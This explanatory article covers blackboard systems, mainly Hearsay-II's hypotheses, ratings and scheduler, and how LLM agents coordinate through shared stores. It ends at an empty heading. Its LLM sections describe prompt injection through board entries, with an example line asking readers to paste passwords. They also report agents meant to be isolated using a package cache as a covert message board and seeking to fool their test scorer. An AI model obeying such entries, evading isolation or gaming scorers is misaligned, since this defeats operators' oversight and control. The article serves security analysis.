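# Shared Blackboards Among AI Agents: How They Coordinate Work and How They Spread Errors, Injected Text and Unsanctioned Goals

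## What a blackboard system is and why LLM agents use one

A blackboard system is a group of specialist programs that solve a problem together by reading and writing one shared store, the blackboard, rather than calling or messaging one another. Each program can run when something in the store matches a condition its author wrote, and a separate component decides which program runs next. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the design in the 1970s for a system that understood speech, and others soon applied it to sonar, image interpretation and planning. Groups of AI agents built on large language models (LLMs) now cooperate through shared stores too. Designers give some groups a blackboard, while other groups happen to share a folder or cache that serves the same purpose.

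The design lets contributors build on each other's work without knowing who the others are. This also causes its main weakness, because the others may adopt whatever one contributor writes, including mistakes, hostile instructions and plans that nobody approved.

### Specialists around a board

Corkill's 1991 article *Blackboard Systems* explains the idea with an analogy to human experts in a room. Someone writes the problem and the first data on a large board, and the experts watch it. When one of them sees enough on the board to apply her expertise, she adds her contribution, which may give a colleague what he needs to add his own. They continue until the board holds a solution, without dealing with each other directly.

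This picture already contains much of the design. The experts never trained as a team, so a new one can join or a weak one leave without the others changing how they work. They do need a notation that everyone can read. The board keeps contributions that look useless at first because some turn out to matter much later. Somebody also has to decide who gets the chalk. Corkill remarks that having a single piece of chalk is already a rule of sorts, but it favours the fastest expert over the most suitable one.

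In software the picture becomes three parts:

- The blackboard is a store open to all the programs. It holds the input data, partial solutions and rival alternatives. An entry is any single item in it.
- The knowledge sources are the specialists. Each is a separate program with a condition that triggers it and an action that changes the blackboard. One may be a set of rules and another a neural network, since the others never see its insides.
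- The control component, or scheduler, ranks the waiting actions and chooses which runs next.

*The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, by Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, reports that researchers at the field's first open workshop, in Seattle in 1987, settled on much the same list. The researchers expected designs to differ most in the control part.

A blackboard system needs a scheduler as well as a shared store and contributors. Corkill's extreme counterexample is a set of Fortran routines that communicate through a common block of memory, with no separate mechanism to choose which routine should act on the data. By that standard, many of the stores that LLM agents share today are blackboards but not blackboard systems, because they have no scheduler. This is a real loss because classical systems used the scheduler to decide which entries deserved more work.

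### One turn of the cycle

One example is Hearsay-II, the Carnegie Mellon speech system. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes its working cycle in detail. Suppose one program has just written its guess at a syllable.

1. The new entry counts as a change. Every knowledge source has declared in advance which kinds of change concern it, so the programs do not have to keep scanning the whole board.
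2. The change triggers the sources that declared an interest in syllables, among them one that proposes words. Its condition program looks over the nearby entries to see whether there is real work to do. If there is, an action joins the queue, along with a short description of the entries that set it off and the changes it would probably make.
3. The scheduler gives everything in the queue a priority. It knows no phonetics, so it relies on those descriptions and on the general state of the board.
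4. The action with the highest priority runs and writes several candidate words. Each of these is a change, and the cycle begins again.

The same program can be in the queue several times, once for each syllable it might work on. The loop ends when the board holds a complete sentence with a high enough rating, or when the system runs out of time or memory. At each step, the system takes the action that looks most promising given the current state of the blackboard, rather than following an order fixed beforehand. This is called opportunistic control.

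### The problem that the design answered

The Hearsay-II team had to work with noisy speech and incomplete rules for interpreting it. Because the rules were incomplete, each knowledge source would often be wrong even about clean data. Erman and colleagues call such sources "error-full". In their example, a listener cannot distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings". Those two uncertainties already produce four candidate phrases, and a real utterance has many more uncertainties.

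A blackboard lets a program keep competing guesses while it works outward from whichever looks strongest, and lets evidence of one kind make up for a weak judgment of another. This helps with tasks such as speech recognition, where no one can say in advance which decisions are best to make first. If a program settled every syllable before considering words, and every word before considering grammar, its early mistakes would carry through to everything that followed. Keeping every possibility instead would leave it with too many to process.

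Blackboards also had an engineering benefit, because a program that writes to one doesn't need a list of recipients. STScI (2012) describes the problems with an earlier data-processing system at the Space Telescope Science Institute, whose parts communicated by messages. The controlling process had to know where to send every message, and if a recipient stopped running, control of the entire system became ambiguous.

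*The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) dates the development of Hearsay-II to between 1971 and 1976. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, the system eventually interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly. By then the design had already spread. ARPA, the American defence research agency, had asked scientists at Stanford whether AI could identify ships from the sounds that underwater microphones picked up. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) compares the task to bugging an embassy cocktail party from the basement. Many people talk at once over background noise, and the guests of greatest interest speak quietly. The Stanford team began in 1972 and spent much of the first year learning that the method of an earlier chemistry program, which systematically generated and pruned possible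 answers, did not fit. Then they came across the Hearsay-II model and rebuilt it for sonar.

Enough variants followed that Penny Nii, who had done most of the detailed design of the sonar system, wrote a two-part survey in 1986 to define the term. The second part, *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, distinguishes systems with built-in knowledge of one task from "skeletal" systems, which provide the machinery and leave the user to supply the knowledge.

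Few of these systems reached everyday use. Corkill reports two explanations from Lee Erman, one of Hearsay-II's designers: the benefits do not show on simple problems, and people who use a blackboard to explore a hard problem often come to understand it well enough to write an ordinary program without one. Both explanations also suggest why the design has come back, since designers now give language models large, loosely specified jobs where the contributors make mistakes and nobody has written down the steps.

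### What an LLM agent reads

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. At each step, the surrounding software gives the model some text, and the model outputs an action, such as opening a file. The software then carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at one step. The model's next action depends only on its training and the text in that window.

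This can leave an agent seeing very little of the other agents' work. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which each agent received its instructions and a record of its own earlier steps, including whatever the store had returned to it, but not the other agents' steps. One agent's work could reach another only if the first wrote it to the store and the second looked there. Entries in the store did not include the author's name.

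A shared store therefore keeps results that no longer fit in any LLM agent's context window and makes them available to agents that would otherwise never see them. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which revived the blackboard to study the security of agent groups, adds that agents can post proposals and commitments to a common log instead of sending custom messages between every pair. The log also gives researchers one place to inspect what the agents wrote to each other. But a single board for all agents can fill each agent's context with conversations that do not concern it, so *Terrarium* uses several boards with separate memberships.

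### An entry that can act as an instruction

The old and new systems differ most in what happens when a contributor reads an entry. A word entry in Hearsay-II had fixed fields for a label from a set list, a position in the utterance, and a rating of how well the evidence supported it. Other programs used those fields in their computations. A wrong label could waste processor time or cause the system to recognize the wrong sentence, but it could not make a program do anything its author had not written into it.

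Nakamura and colleagues contrast LLM agents, which mostly write free text, with the older coordination algorithms their work builds on, in which messages follow engineered formats. A language model takes in its operator's instructions, its own notes and the latest entry from the blackboard as a single sequence of text. Developers can label the entry as untrusted and train the model to be wary of it, but the label doesn't force the model to do so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) states in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that nothing in current models enforces a boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt.

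Prompt injection exploits that gap. It is text within material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, a shared file of test results could contain an extra line asking whoever reads it to paste the project's passwords underneath. An LLM agent might comply, whereas a classical knowledge source would have found no valid fields in the line.

SQL injection, the other attack in the NCSC's title, slips commands into a database through a field meant for data. Database engineers can prevent it with "parameterised" queries, which Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* describes as stopping the database engine from interpreting any input as a command. Language models have no equivalent defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's warning that defenders may never fully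 eliminate the vulnerability and should concentrate on limiting the damage.

The difficulty is greater on a blackboard, because the agents are supposed to act on what others write. An ordinary entry such as "The login test fails, someone should check the date parser" is also a request. An agent that ignored every request on the board would be hard to hijack that way, but it wouldn't be much use to the other agents.

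### Stores built for coordination and stores that permit it

Quite different pieces of software now do a blackboard's work for LLM agents:

- message pools and event logs, where any agent can post and all can read
- shared documents, folders and code repositories
- task lists, where one agent adds a job and another picks it up
- memory stores, which keep notes from earlier work and often retrieve them by similarity of meaning
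- caches and scratch directories, which hold downloaded software or half-finished results

Nakamura and colleagues also count tuple spaces among the modern forms. A tuple space is a shared store where programs leave records and other programs fetch them by content, without either addressing the other.

Designers set up message pools and task lists so that agents can coordinate, but agents can also communicate through storage built for other purposes. A package cache, for example, is there to avoid downloading the same software twice. If one agent can write to it and another can see what it wrote, the two have a channel, even if nobody planned it. Abrahamsson and colleagues point out that companies now run many agents side by side, often sharing caches, scratch directories and memory services. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)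 documents a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used a package cache as a message board.

Stigmergy is coordination through the traces that actions leave in a shared medium, as when termites build a nest by responding to what earlier termites have deposited. It requires no messages and no intention to communicate, so agents can coordinate through a channel that nobody has noticed. This makes a group of agents harder to secure, because a designer can control and log who writes to a message pool but can't do so for an unnoticed channel.

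### Errors, injected text and unsanctioned goals

An error is a false entry made by mistake. Suppose one agent misreads a log and writes that the database is down. A second agent plans around the outage and records its plan. A third agent then finds two entries that seem to agree, although both rest on the same misreading. Catching this requires tracing an entry back to its evidence, which is possible only if the blackboard keeps provenance, a record of who wrote each entry and what it is based on.

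Injected text works as a command and often comes from outside the group, for instance in a web page that an agent has copied onto the board. Comparing it with evidence does not help much, since "send this file to the following address" makes no claim that could be false. The source's authority to give orders needs checking instead. Injected text can also spread errors, because a command may tell an agent to write something untrue, and agents that never saw the command will then unknowingly pass on the falsehood.

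An unsanctioned goal is one that agents pursue although no operator or user gave it to them or would approve of it. It can arise without an attacker or a false entry. METR found that many of the agents on the July 2026 message board were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their tests. An accurate note about the scorer was more useful to them than a mistaken one, and a filter that removed every falsehood and every outsider's command could have let such a note through.

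## How Hearsay-II stored, linked and rated uncertain hypotheses

Most of the words that Hearsay-II's programs wrote on the blackboard were wrong, though none of the errors were deliberate. The system still understood 90 percent of the sentences in a small test, which used 22 sentences from one speaker. It could do this because the entries carried ratings and links to their evidence, and because programs with different kinds of knowledge checked each other's guesses before the system settled on an answer.

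### Levels and the entries on them

The blackboard had layers, called levels, and each level held guesses about one size of unit. Erman and colleagues describe the version of September 1976. Above the raw sound measurements, it had these levels:

| Level | What an entry stands for | Programs that write it |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | A short stretch of sound, with a score for each of 98 speech-sound labels | SEG |
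| Syllable | A rough class of syllable, such as a nasal followed by an "I-like" vowel | POM |
| Word | One word of the vocabulary | MOW, VERIFY |
| Word sequence | A few neighbouring words that may belong together | WORD-SEQ |
| Phrase | A run of words that the full grammar allows, up to a whole sentence | PARSE, CONCAT |

The designers called such an entry a hypothesis because it proposed part of a solution and might be wrong. Each hypothesis belonged to one level and took its label from that level's list. At the word level, the list was the vocabulary of 1,011 words, so a program could write the wrong word but not one outside the vocabulary.

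Every hypothesis also had a time span and a credibility rating. In the example below, the entry for the word ANY covers the recording from 0.24 to 0.49 seconds and has a rating of 65, on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100. A hypothesis's credibility depends on the alternatives as well as the evidence for it. At first, almost any word could have occurred at any moment, and confidence in one word grows as evidence rules out the others.

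The original plan, described in Erman and Lesser's *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (1975), was more elaborate. It gave each hypothesis separate ratings for prior knowledge, support from lower levels and expectations from higher ones. Other fields recorded how much computation the system had spent on the hypothesis and gave its status as "unrated", "neutral", "verified", "guaranteed" or "rejected". The fields were the same at every level, so a new program could read the others' entries without a custom format for each.

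### Links to evidence, and rivals side by side

A link joins a hypothesis to a lower one that supports it. For instance, the hypotheses for the words AND and FELDMAN support the phrase AND FELDMAN, which can itself support longer phrases. The 1975 design had several types of link. One type required all of the supporting hypotheses, another required only one of them, and a third required them to occur in a set order. Each link also had a strength, which could be negative when one hypothesis was evidence against another.

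Several phrases could share a single word entry, so new evidence about the word was available to all of them. Erman and Lesser's example is a question that begins "would you", which people often slur into something like "would-ja". The blackboard holds both the full and the slurred pronunciation of "you", along with two rival analyses of the sentence. One analysis works with either pronunciation, and the other works only with the full one.

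Suppose a program finds that the slurred "j" sound is very unlikely. The rating of the slurred pronunciation falls, which may lower the rating of "you" and then of the first analysis. The second analysis keeps its rating because a small table in the "you" entry, called the "connection matrix", records that this analysis does not depend on the slurred form. A single program can pass the change along without knowing any phonetics, because it needs only the ratings and the links. Links like these would also expose the false agreement in the earlier database outage example, where two entries rested on one misreading.

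Two hypotheses are rivals if they are at the same level and cover much the same stretch of speech. The blackboard kept both rivals, such as "rings" and "brings". According to Erman and Lesser (1978), the September 1976 version of Hearsay-II never deleted a hypothesis, though programs could mark one as rejected or stop working on it.

### Cheap guesses and stricter checks

Two programs, POM and MOW, made a rough first selection of words, because comparing all 1,011 words with the sound at every point in the recording would have been too slow. POM located the centre of each syllable and worked outward from it, typically posting three to eight rival syllable classes. MOW then looked up each class in a reversed dictionary, which listed the words containing it. This produced about 50 candidate words for each syllable position.

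A stricter procedure called WIZARD rated the candidates. It had a network of possible pronunciations for each word in the vocabulary, and it searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound segments. It gave closer matches higher ratings. MOW used these ratings to select which candidates to post on the blackboard, and kept the rest in a private store in case the system needed them later.

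Even after WIZARD's work, the entries were poor. Erman and colleagues report that MOW's words included only about 75 percent of those spoken. A correct word ranked about 4.5 on average, against about 20 wrong words for the same stretch of speech. The 1978 report gives a slightly better average rank of about three, against five to 25 wrong words. By either count, a program that took the top-rated word at each point would usually have been wrong.

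Hearsay-II could use grammar to recover a word that its first pass through the sound had missed. Better ratings could not help with the missing quarter of the words, since there was no entry to rate. A program called PREDICT took a phrase on the blackboard and used the grammar to list every word that could come immediately before or after it. VERIFY then checked each word against the sound, first looking on the blackboard, then in MOW's private store, and finally running WIZARD on the word.

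WORD-SEQ, the program that assembled words into short sequences, also started with an approximation. It used a table that recorded, for every ordered pair of words, whether the second could ever follow the first. Only 1.7 percent of the pairs were allowed. WORD-SEQ also checked that the timing between adjacent words was plausible, and used statistics from earlier runs to decide which sequences to keep.

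Checking the pair table took less than 1 percent of the processing time of the full grammar, but it could let through ungrammatical sequences. For example, every neighbouring pair in "the cats on the mat is asleep" is acceptable in ordinary English, but the sentence is wrong. PARSE therefore applied the full grammar only to the few sequences that WORD-SEQ had selected, and marked those that failed as rejected.

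In both cases, a method that needs little computation is worth using, even if it adds errors, as long as it saves more computation than correcting those errors later requires. This only works if the stricter program examines the guess before much else depends on it.

### ANY against REDDY

Erman and colleagues follow one sentence through the whole system. In a 2.25-second recording, a speaker asks a database of computer science abstracts, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" MOW posts 90 words, of which four are correct (ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN). It misses ANY and FEIGENBAUM.

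WORD-SEQ builds four starting points from these words: ARE at the beginning of the sentence (97), AND FELDMAN at the end (90), EIGHT (85) and SHAW AND MARVIN (75). The last two are false, but PARSE accepts all four because a false guess can still be grammatical.

PREDICT lists 292 words that could follow ARE. VERIFY rejects 277 because they do not match the sound, which leaves 15. The highest rated is REDDY (85), the surname of one of Hearsay-II's designers, and the correct word, ANY, is second (65). CONCAT, which joins words to phrases, creates both ARE REDDY (91) and ARE ANY (86). A system that kept only the highest-rated hypothesis would have discarded ARE ANY and misrecognized the sentence.

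The scheduler, described in the next section, tries two of the other starting points instead of immediately extending either phrase. EIGHT soon fails because the grammar allows only SEVEN before it, and SEVEN does not match the sound. AND FELDMAN does better, since VERIFY finds FEIGENBAUM (80) in front of it, and the three words together get a rating of 85.

Several words could come before FEIGENBAUM, and the resulting phrases are almost tied. With BY the phrase gets 84, and with ABOUT, CITE or NOT it gets 83. The difference appears one word further back:

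- Before ABOUT FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN, the grammar allows only WHAT, which matches the sound very badly (10).
- Before the version with CITE, the best match is THESE (25).
- Before the version with BY, the grammar allows ten words. One of them is ANY, which is already on the blackboard with its 65.

ANY now fits between ARE and BY, and the two searches that found it started from opposite ends of the sentence. REDDY matched the sound better and ended at 0.52 seconds, exactly where BY began, but it was not one of the ten words the grammar allowed before BY.

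ANY is also the last word of ARE ANY, so CONCAT merges the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85. About 80 percent of such merged phrases were correct with this grammar. With more complex grammars the figure fell to about 35 percent, so two searches that met in the middle could still both be wrong.

The wrong word could still be chosen, because ARE REDDY is still rated 91. STOP, the program that decides when to finish, now deactivates several dozen hypotheses that have no prospect of growing into a better sentence than the one already found, but ARE REDDY stays active. The grammar allows three words after it, and the best match is CITED (60). ARE REDDY CITED is rated 80, and adding BY leaves the rating at 80. The only possible next word is a second, badly matching ANY (30). With nothing promising left to try, STOP accepts the correct sentence.

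At the end, REDDY still had its rating of 85 and ANY still had its 65. REDDY was a good match for the sound, but Hearsay-II chose ANY because it, unlike REDDY, could be part of a credible whole sentence.

### RPOL and the problem of combining ratings

A program called RPOL rated hypotheses. It ran at high priority immediately after any action that created or changed a hypothesis, so the scheduler had a current rating. RPOL combined the ratings that other programs had attached to the hypothesis with the ratings of the hypotheses linked to it. Once STOP had a complete sentence, RPOL also discarded each new phrase that could not beat that sentence.

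In the first complete version, from January 1976, RPOL passed rating changes along the links, much as in the "would you" example. In the successful September version, Erman and Lesser explain, programs never revised the credibility of an existing hypothesis and created a new one instead. So when later evidence favoured ANY, it affected the ratings of new, longer phrases but not the rating of ANY itself.

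The January version got only about 10 percent of sentences right, with a vocabulary of 250 words. The team had replaced almost all of the programs by September, so this low score is not evidence that revising ratings did harm. Erman and Lesser regarded the unused ability as a weakness of their implementation. The links had become too slow and too complicated to analyse. A phrase in the January version could rest on a mix of words that programs had fully verified, partly verified or not checked at all. The information stored with the phrase did not adequately show this, and tracing all its links took a lot of computation.

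A phrase's single rating could also hide a poorly supported word. Late in the example, CONCAT adds the word AND, which is rated only 25 at that point, to ARE REDDY. The new phrase gets a rating of 78, even though the plain average of its three words' ratings is 69.

Combining ratings is difficult because an 80 may mean near certainty from one program and much less from another. Erman and colleagues call Hearsay-II's method of combining them "ad hoc". They contrast it with HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), a rival speech system that the company Bolt Beranek and Newman built in the same research programme. HWIM's designers calibrated each knowledge source's ratings by running it on test data, then combined the ratings with Bayes' theorem.

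Bayes' theorem tells us how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a hypothesis is true:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often true hypotheses produce this evidence ÷ how often false ones do)

As an invented example, suppose tests show that a sound-matching program gives a score of about 80 to 30 percent of the correct words and 10 percent of the wrong ones. A score of 80 then triples the odds that a word is correct. If a second program's score doubles them, the two scores together multiply the odds by six. Odds of 1 to 20 would rise to 6 to 20, a probability of about 23 percent. If a program gave 80 to correct and wrong words about equally often, that score would barely change the odds.

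This makes it easier to add or replace a knowledge source, because the designers can measure how reliable its scores are. But multiplying the two effects is valid only if the programs make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same faulty measurement, the calculation counts one piece of evidence twice.

It is hard to say how much calibration helped in practice. HWIM misunderstood 56 percent of its test sentences, far more than Hearsay-II. But HWIM's travel-planning language allowed many more words at each point, and the two systems differed in most other respects too.

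### What each safeguard assumed about contributors

The fixed levels and labels required only that programs write in the agreed format. This was easy to enforce, but a correctly formatted hypothesis could still be wrong. The incorrect hypothesis REDDY, for example, was a valid word with a valid time span.

The links required more trust, because each program recorded the evidence for its own inferences, and a faulty program could record the wrong evidence. Provenance should also include which program wrote a hypothesis, but Erman and Lesser's 1975 list of fields has no place for that. The omission was deliberate, because anonymous entries made the programs easier to replace. This was reasonable for a research team that had written every program itself and could repair a bad one between runs.

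Keeping competing hypotheses helps only if some contributor has produced the right one and the system doesn't abandon it too early. Hearsay-II sometimes failed to meet these conditions. HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon system, had no blackboard. It compared the sound with one large network of all the sentences the grammar allowed. This was fast enough that HARPY could continue with a partial answer even after several segments matched poorly. On the same test data, HARPY misunderstood 5 percent of sentences and Hearsay-II misunderstood 9 percent. Erman and colleagues think one reason was that HARPY was less likely to discard the correct path, though they also mention its better rules for how words run together and its more extensive tuning.

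Ratings are reliable only if contributors report their confidence honestly and with some accuracy. RPOL calculated ratings from numbers that other programs supplied, so a program that overrated all its guesses would have raised the rating of every phrase it contributed to. HWIM's calibration would have corrected for a program that consistently overrated its guesses in testing, but not for one that rated them differently afterwards.

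Using one kind of knowledge to check another assumes that the two produce errors in different places. Some experimental evidence suggests that this was true in Hearsay-II. In a simulation of the system on several processors, researchers turned off the locks that stopped programs from changing the same data at the same time. They expected the resulting inconsistencies to cause mistakes, but accuracy did not fall. Erman and Lesser explain that a change to an entry would often trigger the same program to redo its work, and that otherwise a program "with a different view of the problem" could correct the result. The simulation used an early version that worked only upward from the sound, so it did not test the grammar checks that decided between ANY and REDDY.

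Some of the checks that look independent relied on the same program and data. WIZARD rated MOW's words, and VERIFY also used WIZARD to test the words that the grammar predicted. In both cases, WIZARD compared pronunciations with the same segments from SEG. If SEG mislabelled a sound, WIZARD could give a wrong word a high rating in MOW's list and then confirm it for VERIFY. The grammar was the only check that did not depend on those segments, and it could reject a wrong word only if the word did not fit the sentence.

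## How the scheduler chose what to do next

Hearsay-II often had more than 200 tasks waiting at once, according to Erman and Lesser, and running one usually created others. The researchers' computer could run only some of them, so the order in which it ran tasks also determined which hypotheses reached the board. A computer with vastly more power and memory could have run every task and then picked the best sentence from the finished board.

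Hayes-Roth and Lesser (1976), in *Focus of Attention in a Distributed-Logic Speech Understanding System*, call this the focus-of-attention problem. They define it as finding a method that minimizes the number of actions, or the processing time, needed to reach an arbitrarily low error rate in interpreting speech. By this definition, a scheduler that finishes quickly by ignoring the correct words has not solved the problem.

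Other speech systems of the time used a central program with built-in rules about which knowledge source to call and when. Hayes-Roth and Lesser rejected this because adding or removing a knowledge source would have meant revising the central program. They also doubted that anyone could work out in advance the right sequence of calls for every pattern of data. Hearsay-II's scheduler therefore had to rank actions without built-in information about the knowledge sources that would carry them out.

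### Describing an action before it runs

The only way to find out exactly what an action will do is to run it, which is what the scheduler is trying to avoid. Hearsay-II relied instead on the description that came with each action in the queue, which had two parts:

- The stimulus frame is the set of hypotheses that triggered the action.
- The response frame is a rough statement of the changes the action will probably make, such as a new hypothesis or a new link, with the level and the stretch of time where they will appear.

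For MOW, the program that proposed words, the stimulus frame held a syllable hypothesis. The response frame described the expected result as new word hypotheses covering at least the same stretch of time, but it didn't name the words because MOW still had to find them. For VERIFY, which checked predicted words against the sound, the descriptions included the number of words to check and the time and rating of the phrase used to predict them.

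Every knowledge source described its actions in the same terms, so the scheduler could compare a proposal about syllables with one about grammar. The scheduler recalculated an action's priority if the rating of a hypothesis in the action's stimulus frame changed, or if another program posted something that made the expected result more or less useful.

### Five principles from a hunt for oil

Hayes-Roth and Lesser compare the scheduler's task to spending money on a search for oil. Geologists, seismologists and drilling teams all cost money and can be wrong, and some cannot begin until others report. The comparison illustrates five principles:

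1. Competition: run the best of several alternatives first. If a seismologist has already established whether there is oil at a site, sending a geologist to answer the same question is a waste.
2. Validity: prefer actions that work on more credible data.
3. Significance: prefer actions with more important results. Filing a claim on the land should come before drilling, although the hunt needs both.
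4. Efficiency: prefer knowledge sources that are reliable and cheap to run. Of two equally reliable geologists, hire the one who charges less.
5. Goal satisfaction: prefer actions that help with a current goal. If the managers want to know the depth of the water at a site, they have an extra reason to send a team whose ordinary work would measure it.

The goals in the last principle were also entries. A knowledge source could post a goal such as "create word hypotheses between these two times", and the scheduler would then favour actions whose response frames matched it. WORD-CTL, for example, used goals to set how many words MOW should try to propose in each part of the recording. A goal was the closest thing in Hearsay-II to an instruction on the blackboard, but it could change only how much work a program did and when, not what kind of work.

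Researchers could also use goals to impose a whole search strategy. To make the system work strictly upward from the sound, a small control program would give the lowest level infinite utility and the higher levels infinite negative utility, then release the levels one at a time. This let researchers compare strategies without rewriting the other knowledge sources. Later systems such as Hearsay-III and BB1 put control decisions on a separate blackboard.

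### Calculating desirability

Hayes-Roth and Lesser turn the principles into a calculation. They first give each hypothesis *h* a value, V(h), which increases with its level, duration and credibility rating. A complete sentence with the highest possible rating has the maximum value.

They then define the state of the blackboard at each moment *t* of the recording:

S(t) = the largest V(h) among the hypotheses that cover moment t

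S(t) is like a surface that is high where the system has a long, well-supported phrase and low where it has only a few doubtful words.

An action becomes more desirable as each of these increases:

- the credibility of its stimulus frame
- the estimated value of its result, which depends on the reliability of the knowledge source as well as the expected level, duration and credibility of the new hypothesis
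- that estimated value divided by the lowest S(t) in the stretch of time that the result would cover
- the chance that the action will help to satisfy a goal, and the utility of that goal

The division implements the competition principle. A ratio above 1 means the result should improve on what the board already holds somewhere in that stretch, while a ratio below 1 means a better hypothesis already covers that stretch.

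The 1976 paper requires only that desirability rise with each quantity, and leaves the weights to be set by experiment. Giving more weight to the estimated value keeps the system working on its best phrases, while giving more weight to the ratio spreads the work across the recording. This is because the ratio is easier to raise where S(t) is low.

The implementation set the credibility of a stimulus frame to the highest rating of any hypothesis in it, so weaker hypotheses in the frame did not lower its credibility. An action that depended on a phrase rated 90 and a word rated 25 would have counted as working on data rated 90.

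In the sentence about Feigenbaum and Feldman, the scheduler treated FEIGENBAUM as more promising than REDDY, even though FEIGENBAUM had a rating of 80 and REDDY had 85. Erman and colleagues attribute this to FEIGENBAUM's much longer duration, 0.78 seconds against 0.26. The scheduler was also more cautious than a strict best-first search, because it examined phrases that were almost as good as the leader before committing to one.

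### Three waiting actions

As an invented example, suppose that a recording has two halves. In the first half, the best phrase gives the blackboard a state of 60. In the second half, the state is 40. Three actions are waiting, and a simple formula that fits the requirements ranks them:

desirability = expected value × (expected value ÷ current state) + bonus for a goal

| Waiting action | Expected value | Current state | Desirability at first | Desirability after a stall |
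|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: extend the leading phrase in the first half | 66 | 60 | 72.6 | Already run |
| B: extend a rival phrase in the first half | 54 | 60 | 48.6 | 63.6 |
| C: extend a phrase in the second half | 48 | 40 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

With no bonus at the start, the order is A, C, B. The scheduler runs B last because even a successful result would probably be worse than the leading phrase.

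A runs first. It tests many possible next words, but none matches the sound, so the leading phrase does not grow. The state of the first half is still 60, which is high, but it has not risen for some time.

If such a phrase is wrong, Hayes-Roth and Lesser call it a "false peak". A scheduler that always favours the best-looking area can get stuck there, a failure they call "cognitive fixedness". Their remedy is an implicit goal, I(t), which is roughly the inverse of S(t), so it is normally large where the system has interpreted little. But if S(t) does not rise in an area within a set time, the scheduler increases I(t) there anyway.

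In the example, this adds a bonus of 15 to actions in the first half. B rises to 63.6 and overtakes C. If B does better than expected and raises the state above 60, I(t) returns to its usual level. If the state still does not rise, I(t) increases again and the scheduler tries weaker alternatives.

The leading phrase keeps its credibility rating throughout. The scheduler gives competing phrases a turn once work on the leading one stops making progress, even without evidence that the leading phrase is false. This matters for a shared store because a wrong entry can look credible for a long time if no one finds direct evidence against it.

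Hearsay-II's knowledge sources began with high thresholds for how closely the data had to match and how strong a result had to be before they posted it. When no waiting action was desirable enough, the system lowered these thresholds, mainly in poorly understood stretches next to well-understood ones. In the September 1976 version, WORD-CTL could also request more words from MOW if the search stalled.

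### What the experiments measured

Erman and colleagues report two experiments on scheduling. One, taken from *Focus of Attention in the Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System* (Hayes-Roth and Lesser, 1977), compared opportunistic scheduling with no ordering. Without ordering, the system ran every condition program, then every action those programs had queued, and repeated the cycle. It got at least one word wrong in 48 percent of the sentences, compared with 29 percent under opportunistic scheduling, which also took less than half as much processing time.

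The other experiment tested where the search should begin. Hearsay-II normally began from "islands", short sequences of words anywhere in the sentence that looked reliable, and worked outward. The alternative began with single words at the start of the sentence and worked from left to right. The island-driven version had an error rate of 33 percent, against 53 percent for the left-to-right version. For sentences that both got right, the island-driven version needed 70 percent as much processing.

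Each experiment supports opportunistic search over the alternative it tested, but the 29 and 33 percent figures cannot be compared because, as Erman and colleagues warn, the vocabulary, grammar, test sentences, stopping rules and state of the programs varied from one experiment to another. They do not report how many sentences either experiment used.

The final system's figure of 9 percent, from a test on 23 sentences at the end of 1976, is not comparable either. It counts only semantic errors, where the system produced the wrong database query. The system got at least one word wrong in 19 percent of sentences. The semantic error rate also varied between tests, and was 11.8 percent in a separate test on 34 sentences with the same vocabulary and grammar.

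### Why the lower levels ran in a fixed order

Earlier versions of Hearsay-II used opportunistic scheduling at every level, so programs at the levels above and below could start work on an interesting syllable as soon as it appeared. Erman and colleagues found that this was "ineffective and harmful" at the lower levels, because the ratings there were not accurate enough to direct the search.

Several wrong words usually outranked the correct one, so a scheduler that pursued the top-rated word would often have started from a mistake. Any hypothesis built on that word would also have gone onto the blackboard, where it could have triggered more actions.

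In the September 1976 version, the lower levels therefore ran one after another. SEG labelled the sounds of the whole recording before POM proposed any syllables, and POM finished before MOW proposed words. WORD-SEQ then assembled about three to ten short word sequences. The researchers considered the ratings reliable enough for a selective search only after this step.

The researchers gave WORD-SEQ and PARSE higher priority than the programs that extended phrases, so that the system would have several well-rated starting points before it began extending one. They chose these settings by watching training runs and left them unchanged during the tests.

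A sequence of words is a better starting point than a single word because it has passed more checks. One wrong word may match the sound by chance, but two or three wrong words are less likely to all match, fit together in time and form a sequence that the grammar allows.

This helps explain a disagreement between research groups. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) tested every combination of four design choices on 60 simulated utterances, each 0.8 to 2.3 seconds long. One choice was between island-driven search and working from one end of the sentence. SRI found island-driven search worse than some forms of left-to-right search, and experiments with the rival HWIM system gave the same result.

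Erman and colleagues attribute the conflict to island size. SRI and the HWIM team started with single-word islands, while Hearsay-II started with islands of several words. When the Hearsay-II team tried single-word islands, those islands also did worse than left-to-right search.

This makes the result of 33 against 53 percent harder to interpret. The left-to-right version in that experiment started from single words, so the two versions differed in the quality of their starting points as well as in where they could start. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra checking rather than from the freedom to start anywhere.

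When the ratings were good enough to use, the scheduler put most of the work into extending whichever phrase was clearly ahead. If several phrases had similar ratings, their extensions had similar priorities and tended to run together, so the system delayed its choice until it had more information. It was still slower and less accurate on harder problems. In the test on 34 sentences, increasing the vocabulary from 250 words to 1,011 doubled the processing time for correctly understood sentences and raised semantic errors from 5.9 to 11.8 percent.

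### When to stop

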